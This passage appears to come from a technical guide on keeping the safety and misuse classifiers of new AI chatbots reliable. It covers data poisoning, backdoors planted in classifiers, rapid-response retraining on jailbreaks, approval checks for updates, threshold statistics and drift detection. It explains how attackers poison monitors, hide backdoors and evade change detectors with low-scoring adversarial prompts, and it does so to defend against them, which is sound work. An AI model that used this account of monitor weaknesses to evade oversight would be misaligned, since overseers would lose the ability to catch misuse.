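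To choose a cap, the operator needs an estimate of how many poisoned examples would do real damage. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives such estimates for three common kinds of anomaly detector and checks them on standard test data. For a centroid detector with a full window of 10,000 examples, hiding the nearest of Kloft and Laskov's web exploits takes nearly 600 poisoned examples. If the operator expects an attacker to control at most 100 accounts, a cap of five examples per account limits the attacker to 500. When the window holds only 100 examples, about six poisoned ones are enough, so even a cap of one could not stop an attacker with six accounts. At that stage, a large vetted set at launch protects the detector better than a cap.

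Per-account caps on training examples help less with neural classifiers. In the *Rapid Poison* experiments, 60 poisoned examples out of 6,000 could badly damage a safety classifier. With a cap of 10, six accounts could supply all 60.

The operator could also divide the data for a vote by account, assigning accounts at random to 100 groups and training a small model on each. An attacker with 50 accounts could then contaminate at most 50 groups, too few to win a vote at *V* = 0.35, however many days the attack lasted. Cretu and colleagues tested only models trained on slices of time, so an operator would need to test the split by account on recorded traffic first.

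### Keeping a frozen copy and a record of sources

Before learning continues, the operator should save read-only copies of the vetted data and the first baseline. If a later version goes wrong, staff can go back to the first baseline. But that baseline may contain attacks that got past the screening, and the saved copy preserves them. To check whether the monitor is correct, and not just whether it has changed, staff should test it on the vetted data.

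The record for each example should show the account and time it came from, the result of every screening test and the version of the monitor that accepted it. Suppose staff discover in the sixth week that 30 accounts were malicious. If each account was limited to 10 examples, those accounts contributed at most 300. Staff can subtract these in seconds if the monitor stores a simple average, but they usually have to retrain a neural network.

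Removing the 300 examples does not undo all the damage. While they were in the baseline, the monitor may have accepted other bad examples that it would otherwise have rejected, and discarded honest ones. Staff need to return to the last version from before the first malicious example and replay the later traffic through it. They can do that only if they have kept the traffic, including the messages the monitor discarded. A retention period of 30 days, like the one Anthropic adopted for Fable 5, would be too short. The operator could store the numbers the monitor calculated from each message instead of the message text. This would reduce the privacy risk, but staff could no longer read the messages to check them.

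### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Contamination that passes every screen can still leave traces in the finished model. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in a neural network that classifies network connections using about 80 measurements, such as duration. They planted backdoors so that an attack with an unusual value in one measurement would pass as harmless. For one type of attack, poisoning 0.002% of the training data made the backdoor work 79% of the time, and poisoning 0.005% made it work every time. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the poisoning.

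To find the backdoor, the researchers changed one measurement at a time and looked for the smallest change that made the network accept most attacks as harmless. This alone was not enough, because clean networks are also very sensitive to some measurements. In one test, the poisoned measurement ranked only 21st in sensitivity.

They therefore used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, to train a second network of the same design on a small set of trusted data. They ran the same search on both networks and ranked the measurements by how differently the two responded. The measurement that had ranked 21st now came first. Spelter and colleagues report rankings for three poisoned networks. The poisoned measurement came first in two and a close second in the third, with a score of 0.889 against 0.914. They give no overall detection rate or false alarm rate.

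The ranking cannot show whether a network is poisoned. The method divides each difference by the largest difference for any measurement, so at least one measurement will score 0.67 or higher even if the network is clean, unless the two networks respond identically. The method is more useful when staff already suspect poisoning and want to know where to look.

The researchers also tried to repair the poisoned networks by removing the neurons that responded most to the backdoor and then training briefly on clean data. At four of five poisoning levels, the backdoor's success rate dropped to between 1% and 3%. At the remaining level, 0.005%, it still worked 26% of the time.

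The search would be much harder for a monitor that reads text, because any phrase could trigger a backdoor and there is no short list of measurements to test. An operator could still train a small classifier on the vetted data alone, run it alongside the full monitor, and have staff read the messages on which the two disagree most. Many of these disagreements would be mistakes by the small classifier rather than signs of a backdoor, since it was trained on less data.

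## Approving updates learned from attacks and user reports

Voting, robust statistics and per-account caps help with traffic that no one has labelled. After launch, misuse classifiers for AI systems learn mostly from a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as attacks that staff have caught and mistakes that users have reported. Someone has usually looked at each example, so a bad one is harder to slip in, but any that gets in has far more influence on the next version.

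### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers look for successful jailbreaks and retrain quickly rather than try to build an unbeatable classifier. The developer gives one successful jailbreak to a language model, which writes many similar ones for other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the classifier on these and on ordinary harmless queries.

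The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, with one observed example of each and 1,000 attempts to generate more. On average, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the generated examples. When the researchers only repeated the observed attack in the training data, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts to generate more examples.

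The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before, but the harmless queries used for training and testing came from the same public collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. A bank with a new chatbot has few harmless messages of its own to train on. If it fills the gap with a public collection, its false positive rate may rise more than the retrained classifier's did.

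Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rapid response among the protections for models that might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. To find jailbreaks, the company runs more powerful classifiers on conversations after they have happened, when no user is waiting for an answer. It also pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires contractors to watch forums and black markets. According to the report, staff can often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but attacks that reveal a deeper weakness may take weeks or months to fix.

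### Learning from whatever looks unfamiliar

Rapid Response depends on someone noticing the attack, whereas the guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* looks for new attacks itself. It compares its internal representation of each prompt with the averages for known safe and unsafe prompts. If the prompt is further from both averages than 99% of the training prompts were from their nearest one, the guardrail classifies it as unfamiliar and updates a small set of added parameters.

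In the tests, this method found 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts. The guardrail then needed a median of only two updates to reach its best performance on a new kind of attack. After the updates, its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85%, against 80% for the best version of Llama Guard. (F1 combines misses and false positives in one number and reaches 100% only if there are none of either.)

Every update in these tests used a real jailbreak, so the tests do not show what happens when a harmless prompt looks unfamiliar. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that the method also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a chatbot that receives 200 harmless messages a day would produce about seven false examples of attacks daily. A new deployment would probably produce more, because local customs, product names and abbreviations are unfamiliar at first. Someone therefore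 has to decide whether an unfamiliar message is harmful before the guardrail learns from it. Harmful messages that look ordinary never trigger an update, as Sangfor's tests on misinformation showed.

### Sangfor's production pipeline

Ming and colleagues call the pipeline behind Sangfor's guardrail Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). It handles new jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the guardrail never learned. The company's security staff learn about new jailbreaks from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and forums. Customer complaints usually reveal the missing subjects. For example, a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

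The pipeline also searches live traffic for subjects that no one has reported. It measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, then groups the conversations that differ most. Staff review only groups of at least 30 conversations and decide whether each represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. New jailbreak techniques also need at least 30 examples, along with a written description.

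Once staff confirm a threat, several language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, all the harmless examples are similar to the harmful ones. In the gambling round, they included requests for material that discourages gambling, so the guardrail could not succeed by blocking every mention of gambling.

Automatic checks then look for badly formed records, wrong labels and gaps in coverage. The pipeline keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. When the team left the easy examples out of the gambling round, the new version blocked 8.8% of harmless test messages instead of 1.5%. An operator who retrains only on reported mistakes will probably have a similar problem.

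Each round trains a new model from the original base on all the examples kept so far. The pipeline releases the model if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points. If the score is below 90, the round goes back for new data. A model in between gets a further stage of corrective training. If the pipeline fails twice on the same threat, staff take over.

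| Stage | Who or what does it | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm the threat and prepare examples | Security staff | 2 hours |
| Generate training data | Language models | 5 hours |
| Check and select the data | Language models and the current guardrail | 3 hours |
| Train the new version | Automatic | 6 hours |
| Corrective training, if needed | Automatic | 8 hours |

A round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process it replaced. People act only to confirm a threat or to take over a failed round. From April to June 2026, the pipeline closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor data.

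These results are impressive, but they come from the system's own developers. "Closed" means that a new version met the release rule and went into production, not that it stops attackers who adapt to it. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the 15 threats. The team chose these six and tested them mostly on Sangfor's own traffic. In the one partly independent check, the final version scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that the pipeline had never trained on. With only 15 cases, the long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were a random sample.

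The release rule can approve a version that wrongly blocks many harmless messages. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, a version that caught every harmful message but wrongly blocked 100 harmless ones would score 95.2 and pass, despite a 10% false positive rate on that subject. Separate limits on misses and false positives would prevent this.

The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time it takes to collect examples of a new threat. Suppose one message in 100 uses a new kind of attack, and staff or software notice all of them. A chatbot with 20,000 messages a day collects 30 examples in under four hours, but one with 200 a day needs 15 days. For a new service, collecting examples could easily take longer than all the later steps combined.

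### Why a few starting examples carry so much weight

An operator could shorten the wait by accepting fewer examples, but each one would have more influence. If 4,000 generated examples draw equally on 30 starting ones, each starting example is the basis for about 133 of them, or 3.3%. With 300 starting examples, each is the basis for about 13. In Rapid Response, a single observed attack can be the basis for all 1,000 generated examples.

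Honest mistakes grow in the same way. Suppose a customer pastes a suspicious email into the bank's chatbot and asks if it is genuine. If a tired reviewer labels the customer's message a phishing attempt, the language model may write hundreds of variations on it, and the next version of the monitor will block customers who are trying to report fraud.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk. Huang and colleagues used Rapid Response to update the classifier that they damaged by poisoning 1% of its training data. Peng and colleagues had already warned that attackers who knew about the procedure might design attacks around it.

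Ming and colleagues say they deliberately keep the human confirmation step because it makes the pipeline hard to poison, but they do not report a test of this. The starting set needs at least 30 conversations, which one person can hold in an afternoon. A cap of 10 examples per account might suit a baseline with 10,000 examples, but it would let three accounts supply all 30 starting examples. One example per account is a better limit for the starting set.

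### What a monitor cannot learn from its own flags

Staff who label only what the monitor flags will find its false positives but none of its misses. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name using the example of a packing plant worker who learns to spot bad apples by sight. The worker can check a guess by tasting the apple, but never finds out whether the apples that go straight into the box were bad. Spam filters and fraud detectors have the same problem.

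Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 150, and staff find that 60 of these are harmful and 90 are not. They now know that 60% of the flags were wrong, but not that the monitor missed 40 harmful messages. Retraining on the 150 labels mainly teaches the monitor to flag less. If attackers then change their wording and the monitor catches only 30 of the next 100 harmful messages, staff see half as many confirmed attacks and may think the problem is going away.

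The remedy is to check some of the messages that the monitor let through. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an older algorithm to pick unflagged items at random for checking. In the example, 40 of the 9,850 unflagged messages are harmful. If staff read 200 unflagged messages at random, they have a 44% chance of finding no harmful ones. If they read 1,000, they will find about four on average, but at five minutes per message this takes 83 hours.

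Staff can save time by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. If half of the misses are among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged messages, staff who read 200 of those will find about eight misses. They should still read some unflagged messages at random, since a new kind of attack may get a very low score.

Some monitors label their own training data, which saves even more work. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten months of jailbreaks and harmless queries from 2023. They trained a detector on one month of human labels, then retrained it every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a detector retrained on human labels. A detector they never retrained caught 95.8%.

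Retraining a detector on its own verdicts worked much less well with a short start. When the first detector had only one week of human labels, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1% after weekly retraining on its own verdicts. It caught 98.0% without any retraining and 99.8% with human labels every week. The gap between the first two figures could be chance, because the researchers ran this comparison once, and at a stricter false positive rate the self-trained detector did better than the one without retraining. But the gap to human labels is large in both cases. This is some of the most direct evidence available that a monitor in its first weeks should not be retrained on its own verdicts.

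The self-labelling experiment also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. Another limit of self-labelling is that when the detector misses an entirely new kind of attack, it labels the attack harmless and trains on that label. Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate check, which starts from conversations where the chatbot gave a harmful answer and tests whether the same wording also gets it to answer other harmful requests. This check missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, far more than the retrained detector did, but it found some new kinds that the detector had missed.

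User reports are also skewed. People complain when a monitor blocks a harmless question, but an attacker who gets a phishing email out of the chatbot has no reason to report it. An operator who relies on such reports will tend to make the monitor more permissive. Some complaints will also come from attackers whom the monitor blocked correctly, so staff should judge the blocked message rather than the complaint. Sangfor is in a better position because its customers are the companies that run the chatbots, and they want to know what got through.

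### An approval procedure

A new version of the monitor should pass five checks before it replaces the current one. *Persona Guardrail* describes the closest published example, a procedure at Uber that mostly changes a written list of permitted and forbidden requests instead of retraining a classifier. A reviewer can read such a change line by line, but a retrained neural network can't be reviewed this way, so testing has to compensate.

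| Check | What staff do | Reason to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source check | Trace each starting example to an account, a time and a reviewer | One source exceeds its cap, or two reviewers disagree about a label |
| Frozen tests | Run both versions on vetted harmful and harmless sets that never enter training | Misses or false positives exceed a limit set in advance |
| Live comparison | Let the new version score real messages without acting, and read the cases where the versions disagree | The new version makes more mistakes in either direction |
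| Limited release | Let the new version act for a small random group of users | False positives or confirmed misses rise |
| Rollback | Keep the old version ready and practise switching back | The switch fails |

For the source check, a second reviewer should label each starting example without seeing the first label. Staff should count near-identical messages from one campaign as a single source, even if they come from many accounts.

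The frozen tests are useful only if they contain nothing related to the training examples. If there are 1,000 variations on one attack, some can easily end up in the test set, where a high score would show only that the classifier had memorised them. Uber puts near-duplicates and attacks from the same campaign entirely in either the training set or the test set. It also keeps three test sets, one each of clear-cut cases, difficult attacks and samples of live traffic, and a new version has to pass all three.

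Uber's results show why misses and false positives need separate limits. In one benchmark test, adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones cut the guardrail's misses from 4.7% to 2.0% of bad messages but raised its false positives from 3.6% to 8.2% of legitimate messages.

Staff should compare each new version with the first one as well as the one before it. Sangfor's rule allows the score on an earlier threat to drop 5 points in every round, so the score on a threat learned in the first round could fall 25 points over the next five without breaking the rule. In practice, that score fell only from 96.7 to 96.2. A less careful operator, or one whose data an attacker was slowly poisoning, might see a larger drop.

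The live comparison reduces how much staff have to read. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 messages, staff can read those 60 and a sample of the rest. A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong, and both can make the same mistake. At Uber, a stronger model judges each unlabelled message without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the model and guardrail differ, and check some where they agree. A chatbot with 200 messages a day would need 50 days to collect 10,000, so its staff should run both versions on stored messages instead.

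Whether a limited release is worthwhile also depends on traffic. If a service receives 20,000 messages a day, releasing the update to 5 per cent of traffic covers 1,000 of them, enough to reveal a serious problem by evening. With 200 messages a day, the same release covers only ten, so a small service might do better to include half of its users for a few days and read every blocked message.

Sangfor can discard a bad version completely, because each round of training starts from the original base model. But if the training data accumulates between rounds, staff also have to remove the examples that caused the trouble when they withdraw the version, or the next round will learn from them again. After the rollback, the old version is still open to the attack that prompted the update.

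Operators should copy Uber's rule that updates need independent approval, including those that software proposes. At Uber, a program groups past errors and suggests updates, but it cannot alter labels, approve its own suggestions or change the live policy.

### When a week is too long

For the bank's chatbot, these checks might take a week. If attackers use a new technique to get five phishing emails a day from it, they would get 35 during the delay. But suppose an unchecked update has a one in ten chance of wrongly blocking 5% of harmless messages, and staff need a day to notice. Skipping the checks would then block an average of one harmless message per update if the chatbot receives 200 a day, and 100 if it receives 20,000. With these made-up but plausible numbers, skipping the checks looks attractive, especially for a small service.

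The calculation leaves out the worse kind of faulty update, which makes the monitor miss more attacks. Customers don't complain about missed attacks, so the fault could last for months. An emergency rule should therefore let staff add blocks quickly but never remove them.

In an emergency, two people could approve a temporary filter for the specific technique after testing it only on the frozen harmless set. The filter would run beside the existing classifier, and the system would block a message if either flagged it, so a faulty filter could cause false positives but no new misses. The filter should expire after a week unless the full update has passed by then, and the examples used to build it should stay out of the training data until staff have checked their source. Such a filter will not stay effective for long. In tests by Peng and colleagues, filters that matched text patterns worked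 well against the observed kind of attack but much less well against modified versions.

Operators also need to define an emergency, or they will end up treating every update as one. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores give a minimum level, which staff can raise but not lower. An operator could reserve the emergency rule for levels 3 and 4, and write a similar scale for other kinds of harm.

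Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, so even a response within a day may be too slow for the most dangerous subjects. The response time of 1 to 10 days in Anthropic's safeguards report is defensible because the company expects someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company is somewhat uncertain about this, and says that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. A developer who doubts the assumption should block the whole subject as soon as a serious jailbreak appears, and keep it blocked until the retrained classifier has passed every check.

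## Setting thresholds and detecting change with little data

The approval checks depend on staff being able to tell when a new version makes too many mistakes. This is difficult in the first weeks because they have few examples and honest traffic is also changing. They may set the threshold badly at launch, and they may be unable to tell whether an attack caused a later change in the scores.

### A threshold based on 100 scores

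Suppose staff have 100 messages they know are harmless and want a false positive rate of about 1%. They could use the highest of the 100 scores as the threshold and flag any later message that scores above it. This works on average if a new harmless message is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101 scores, because it then has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest.

But the operator launches with one threshold, not with the average of many. The true false positive rate is higher than some value *p* only if none of the 100 scores fell among the top share *p* of all harmless scores. Each score avoids that top share with probability 1 − *p*, so if the scores are independent:

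P(true rate > p) = (1 − p)^100

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. So one launch in twenty would have a false positive rate of at least 2.95%, almost three times the target. With 19,800 honest messages a day, that means more than 580 false alarms a day instead of about 200.

The threshold can also be too high, which lets more harmful messages through. Half of the thresholds chosen this way have a true rate below 0.69%, and one in twenty has a true rate below 0.05%.

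More data narrows the range. If the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* harmless scores, the actual false alarm rate follows a beta distribution (a standard way to describe uncertain proportions) with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*.

| Harmless scores | Threshold | Average true rate | Rate exceeded one time in twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Highest | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| 299 | Highest | 0.33% | 1.00% |
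| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.00% | 1.57% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1.00% | 1.17% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 1.00% |

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from ranked scores. Its usual guarantee holds only on average across samples, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, and the beta distribution shows how often an unlucky sample does much worse. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee for the one sample the user has. They had in mind engineering models, such as those that predict stress in aircraft parts, where data for any one region can be scarce. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a stricter rank so that a single threshold meets its target with a chosen confidence.

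As the table shows, an operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can use the 84th highest of 10,000 scores as the threshold. With 299 scores, the operator has to use the highest, and the average rate falls to 0.33%. The threshold is then stricter than necessary in most cases, so the monitor misses more attacks. With only 100 scores, even the highest doesn't give that assurance.

Schirmer and colleagues offer both kinds of guarantee for monitors of language models. With 100 examples and a 1% target, their method for controlling the average allows no false alarms on the examples, so it sets the threshold at their highest score. They recommend the high-confidence method when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data. In their tests, the high-confidence method caught fewer unsafe answers, as expected given its stricter thresholds.

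Staff often try several thresholds on the same examples and keep the one they like best, which makes the result look better than it is. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with an upper limit on the false positive rate that holds for every threshold at once.

A new service has too little data to confirm a very low false-positive rate. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.05%, the figure in Anthropic's trial, an operator needs to score about 6,000 harmless messages and find none above the threshold. A chatbot that receives 200 harmless messages a day takes a month to collect that many, and someone has to check that they are harmless.

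### When the scores are not independent or not clean

The calculation assumes that the 100 scores are independent of each other, that they come from the same distribution as later harmless messages, and that the classifier did not train on them. Early traffic can easily break the first assumption. If the 100 messages come from ten users who each sent ten nearly identical ones, the operator has only about ten independent scores. Setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores gives an average false positive rate of 9%, and one launch in twenty has a rate above 26%. Taking one message per user gives a more accurate estimate of how much independent data the operator has.

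The calculation also assumes that staff labelled every example correctly. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies what happens when a few attacks remain in the supposedly clean set. Attacks usually score high, so they push the threshold up. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than intended but misses more attacks, and this happened on all nine data sets tested.

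A threshold based on the single highest score is especially fragile, because one unnoticed attack can set it. If 1% of early messages are harmful and nobody screens them, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 50, and removing only confirmed attacks. Removing every high scorer without checking would also discard unusual but honest messages, which lowers the threshold too far and increases false alarms. This check is sensible for a new monitor and requires little labeling. But the researchers assume in their analysis that nobody chose the contamination deliberately. An attacker who can plant harmful messages with low scores evades the check, so the monitor still needs a carefully screened baseline.

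### Why traffic changes after a launch

A threshold that works well in the first week may not work in the fifth. The bank's first visitors are likely to include employees, journalists and curious customers, and some of them will try to break the chatbot for fun. Later visitors are more likely to need help with a problem such as a lost card. People also change how they use the chatbot as they gain experience. They may start with polite full sentences, then learn that three words are enough and that it cannot move money, and begin pasting in letters they do not understand.

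The operator causes changes too, by adding features or advertising to new customers. The monitor itself affects traffic, because people reword whatever it blocks.

A modest change in the mix of harmless messages can double the false positive rate. Suppose 1% of harmless messages score above the threshold in the first week. A month later, a fifth of harmless messages contain pasted documents, and 6% of those score above the threshold. The overall false positive rate is now 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%, although the monitor and the older kinds of message haven't changed.

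Most of this is reasoning about how products spread, because published measurements of a chatbot's first weeks are scarce. The closest evidence is Piet and colleagues' comparison of frozen and retrained detectors, but it concerns changing jailbreaks rather than how honest customers behave around a launch.

Some changes are harder to see than a new mix of messages. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which deals with attacks on computer networks, distinguishes a shift in how often familiar behaviours occur from a change in what those behaviours mean. With the second kind, the data can look the same while the old boundary between harmless and harmful no longer works. For example, a request to draft a text message about a missed delivery is ordinary until criminals start using such messages to steal card details. The requests and their scores stay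 the same, but more of the requests now help a fraudster.

### Adapting quickly or slowly

A longer memory makes a monitor harder to poison, but it also leaves the monitor more out of date and prone to errors, as the centroid calculations showed.

Suppose the bank launches a new product and all its customers change how they write that day. At 200 messages a day, a monitor with a window of 1,000 moves 75% of the way to the new average in a week, while one with a window of 10,000 moves only 13%. Now suppose the customers write as before, but an attacker adds another 200 messages a day. After a week, the attacker has moved the centre by 0.75 radii with the smaller window and 0.13 radii with the larger one. The numbers match because an average responds to new data in the same way whoever sends it, so no window size lets the monitor follow customers quickly and attackers slowly.

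A monitor that adapts only when a drift detector reports a change is still vulnerable to attack. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), an attacker can fake a change during a stable period to trigger needless retraining, or send contradictory data during a real change to hinder adaptation.

Waiting for labels helps only if they arrive in time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, points out that poisoned examples may enter a retraining batch before anyone discovers they are poisoned. Similarly, a bank might learn from a victim, weeks later, that its chatbot wrote a phishing email.

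A better approach is to have a program detect changes by comparing live traffic with a fixed reference, and let people who have looked at the messages decide whether the monitor should adapt.

### Comparing recent scores with a fixed reference

Leong (2026) tested a simple program of this kind in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how differently two sets of scores are distributed. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares.

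For example, suppose 95 of the chatbot's 100 reference messages scored 0.2 or less, but only 70 of the latest 100 did. The difference at that score is 0.25, which is the test result if no other score gives a larger difference. After each new message, the window slides forward and the program repeats the comparison. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds a limit that Leong set by running the test on 50 streams of harmless messages.

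The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of changed traffic, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (100 and 200 messages). Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 different ones, most of them harmful. A language model had paraphrased some of the harmful prompts or rewritten them in Singlish. Others were wrapped in long contexts, came from public jailbreak collections, or contained character strings that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier.

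Leong counted a run as a success if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a switch triggered no alarm. By this standard, 694 of the 800 runs succeeded, or 86.8%. Every run eventually raised an alarm, so all 106 failures were early or false alarms. With the window of 100, the successful alarms came an average of 39.7 messages after the switch, or about five hours at 200 messages a day.

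Detection is that fast only when the switch is complete and sudden. It is much slower when changed messages are only part of the traffic. In a simulation with a steady trickle of changed messages, the test caught four cases in five only when those messages made up at least 20% of traffic, and it took about 365 messages to do so. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share but took about 930 messages. Leong's results for CUSUM on realistic mixed traffic conflict, so the method needs local testing before use.

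The program also has a cold start, because it raises no alarms until it has received 200 or 400 messages, twice as many as its window holds. A chatbot with 200 messages a day would therefore have no change detection for its first one or two days.

The reference is the more serious weakness. In the main experiment, it consisted of the first 100 or 200 scores in the stream, all from harmless prompts. A real operator cannot assume that the first prompts are harmless. If an attacker supplies 30% of the first 100 messages and 30% of the later ones, the two sets of scores look alike and the program raises no alarm. If the attacker then stops, the return to harmless traffic could set off the alarm, because the program compares new scores with the contaminated reference.

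A reference of 100 scores is also small. In one test, changed messages rose to 30% of the traffic over 50 messages. With a 100-score reference, the program detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With 500 reference scores, the natural variation between samples was smaller, so Leong could lower the alarm limit from 0.292 to 0.187. The program then detected the change in all 10 streams. An operator should therefore collect several hundred vetted scores before launch, preferably from messages similar to those the chatbot will receive.

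False alarms can increase when traffic differs from the data used to set the threshold. When one classifier received harmless traffic from several sources, including programming questions and creative writing, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalculating the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. A new chatbot has no such sample, so its staff should expect many false alarms in the first weeks and plan to reset the threshold once they have reviewed some real traffic.

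### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

Leong's experiment compares mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference, so the alarm can go off even when the classifier is working perfectly. For example, if the chatbot suddenly receives many phishing requests and the monitor correctly gives them high scores, the scores change even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

The opposite case, in which attacks receive low scores, is more dangerous. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with strings that had caused one of the classifiers to give low scores. A monitor that used only those scores failed to detect the attacks in 38 of 40 runs because they scored like ordinary harmless messages. The test reused the same few prompts, but the problem applies to any monitor that relies only on scores, since attacks become harder to detect as their scores get closer to those of harmless messages.

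Comparing the classifier with a different one works better here. Of 49 attack prompts that the main classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard's score differed enough to raise an alarm on 37. This check suits a new deployment because it needs a limit for normal disagreement between the scores but no long record of local traffic. An attacker with full access to both classifiers can evade it much more often. In a related test with two very similar models, 11 of 20 prompts ended up with safe scores from both, although some had started with a safe score from at least one.

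Leong also tested an automatic repair after the alarm. It gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic, then recalculated the cut-off. For three of the four classifiers, the weights came out almost identical, so the repair did very little, and nothing indicated that it had failed. Compressing the data first helped in the cases where Leong tried it, but an operator should not rely on a repair like this without fresh labels to check it.

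### Estimating when the classifier is wrong

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to measure something closer to accuracy. They leave the safety classifier unchanged and add small probes that read its internal activity. Each probe estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

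The method uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

Across three classifiers and two data sets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had passed. The highest rate, 81%, was with a classifier called Beaver, but the share of harmless items blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. With Llama Guard on the other data set, the system caught 35%, and the share of harmless items blocked fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. A language model labeled the items by applying the policy, and its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time.

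Fitting and calibrating these probes took roughly 9,000 to 13,000 labelled items for each combination, so they would not quickly help a monitor that has only 100 examples. An operator would have to prepare most of those items before launch.

Sandoval and Topcu also use the probes to detect change. Their program tracks how often verdicts look doubtful and raises an alarm when that rate stays above normal. They tested it on ten simulated attack campaigns against Llama Guard, each using a kind of harm absent from the probes' training data, such as fraud or disinformation. After 2,000 clean items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items.

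The program detected all ten campaigns in all 100 runs. When it typically raised the alarm, the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic, and about 7,300 items had passed since the campaign began, including about 420 from the campaign. A busy service would process that many items in nine hours, but a chatbot with 200 messages a day would need more than five weeks. The program also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 clean streams.

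A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores did almost as well. It also detected every campaign, typically at a share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 streams. An operator who only wants to know whether something has changed can therefore start with the simpler test. The probes are more useful for correcting verdicts afterwards.

After each alarm, the system updated the probes on 300 labelled items and tested them on 300 others. It could add more labels up to three times. An update passed if its miss rate and false positive rate were each no more than five percentage points worse than before the campaign. In 79 of 100 cases an update passed, usually on the first attempt. Only 44 of those 79 updates caught more harm than the old probes on the test items, and the typical gain was 1.4 points. With 300 test items, the measured catch rate had a standard error of 3 to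 7 points, so chance decided some of the close cases.

In tests that ran several attack campaigns in a row, the change detector added each campaign to its reference for normal traffic after a successful repair. In two of five such sequences, a later campaign then raised no alarm. By that time, earlier attacks made up 54% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other. The probes had learned to classify those attacks better, but the change detector now counted them as normal. An operator can avoid this by training the classifier on an attack without adding that attack to the reference traffic.

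### What to do when the alarm goes off

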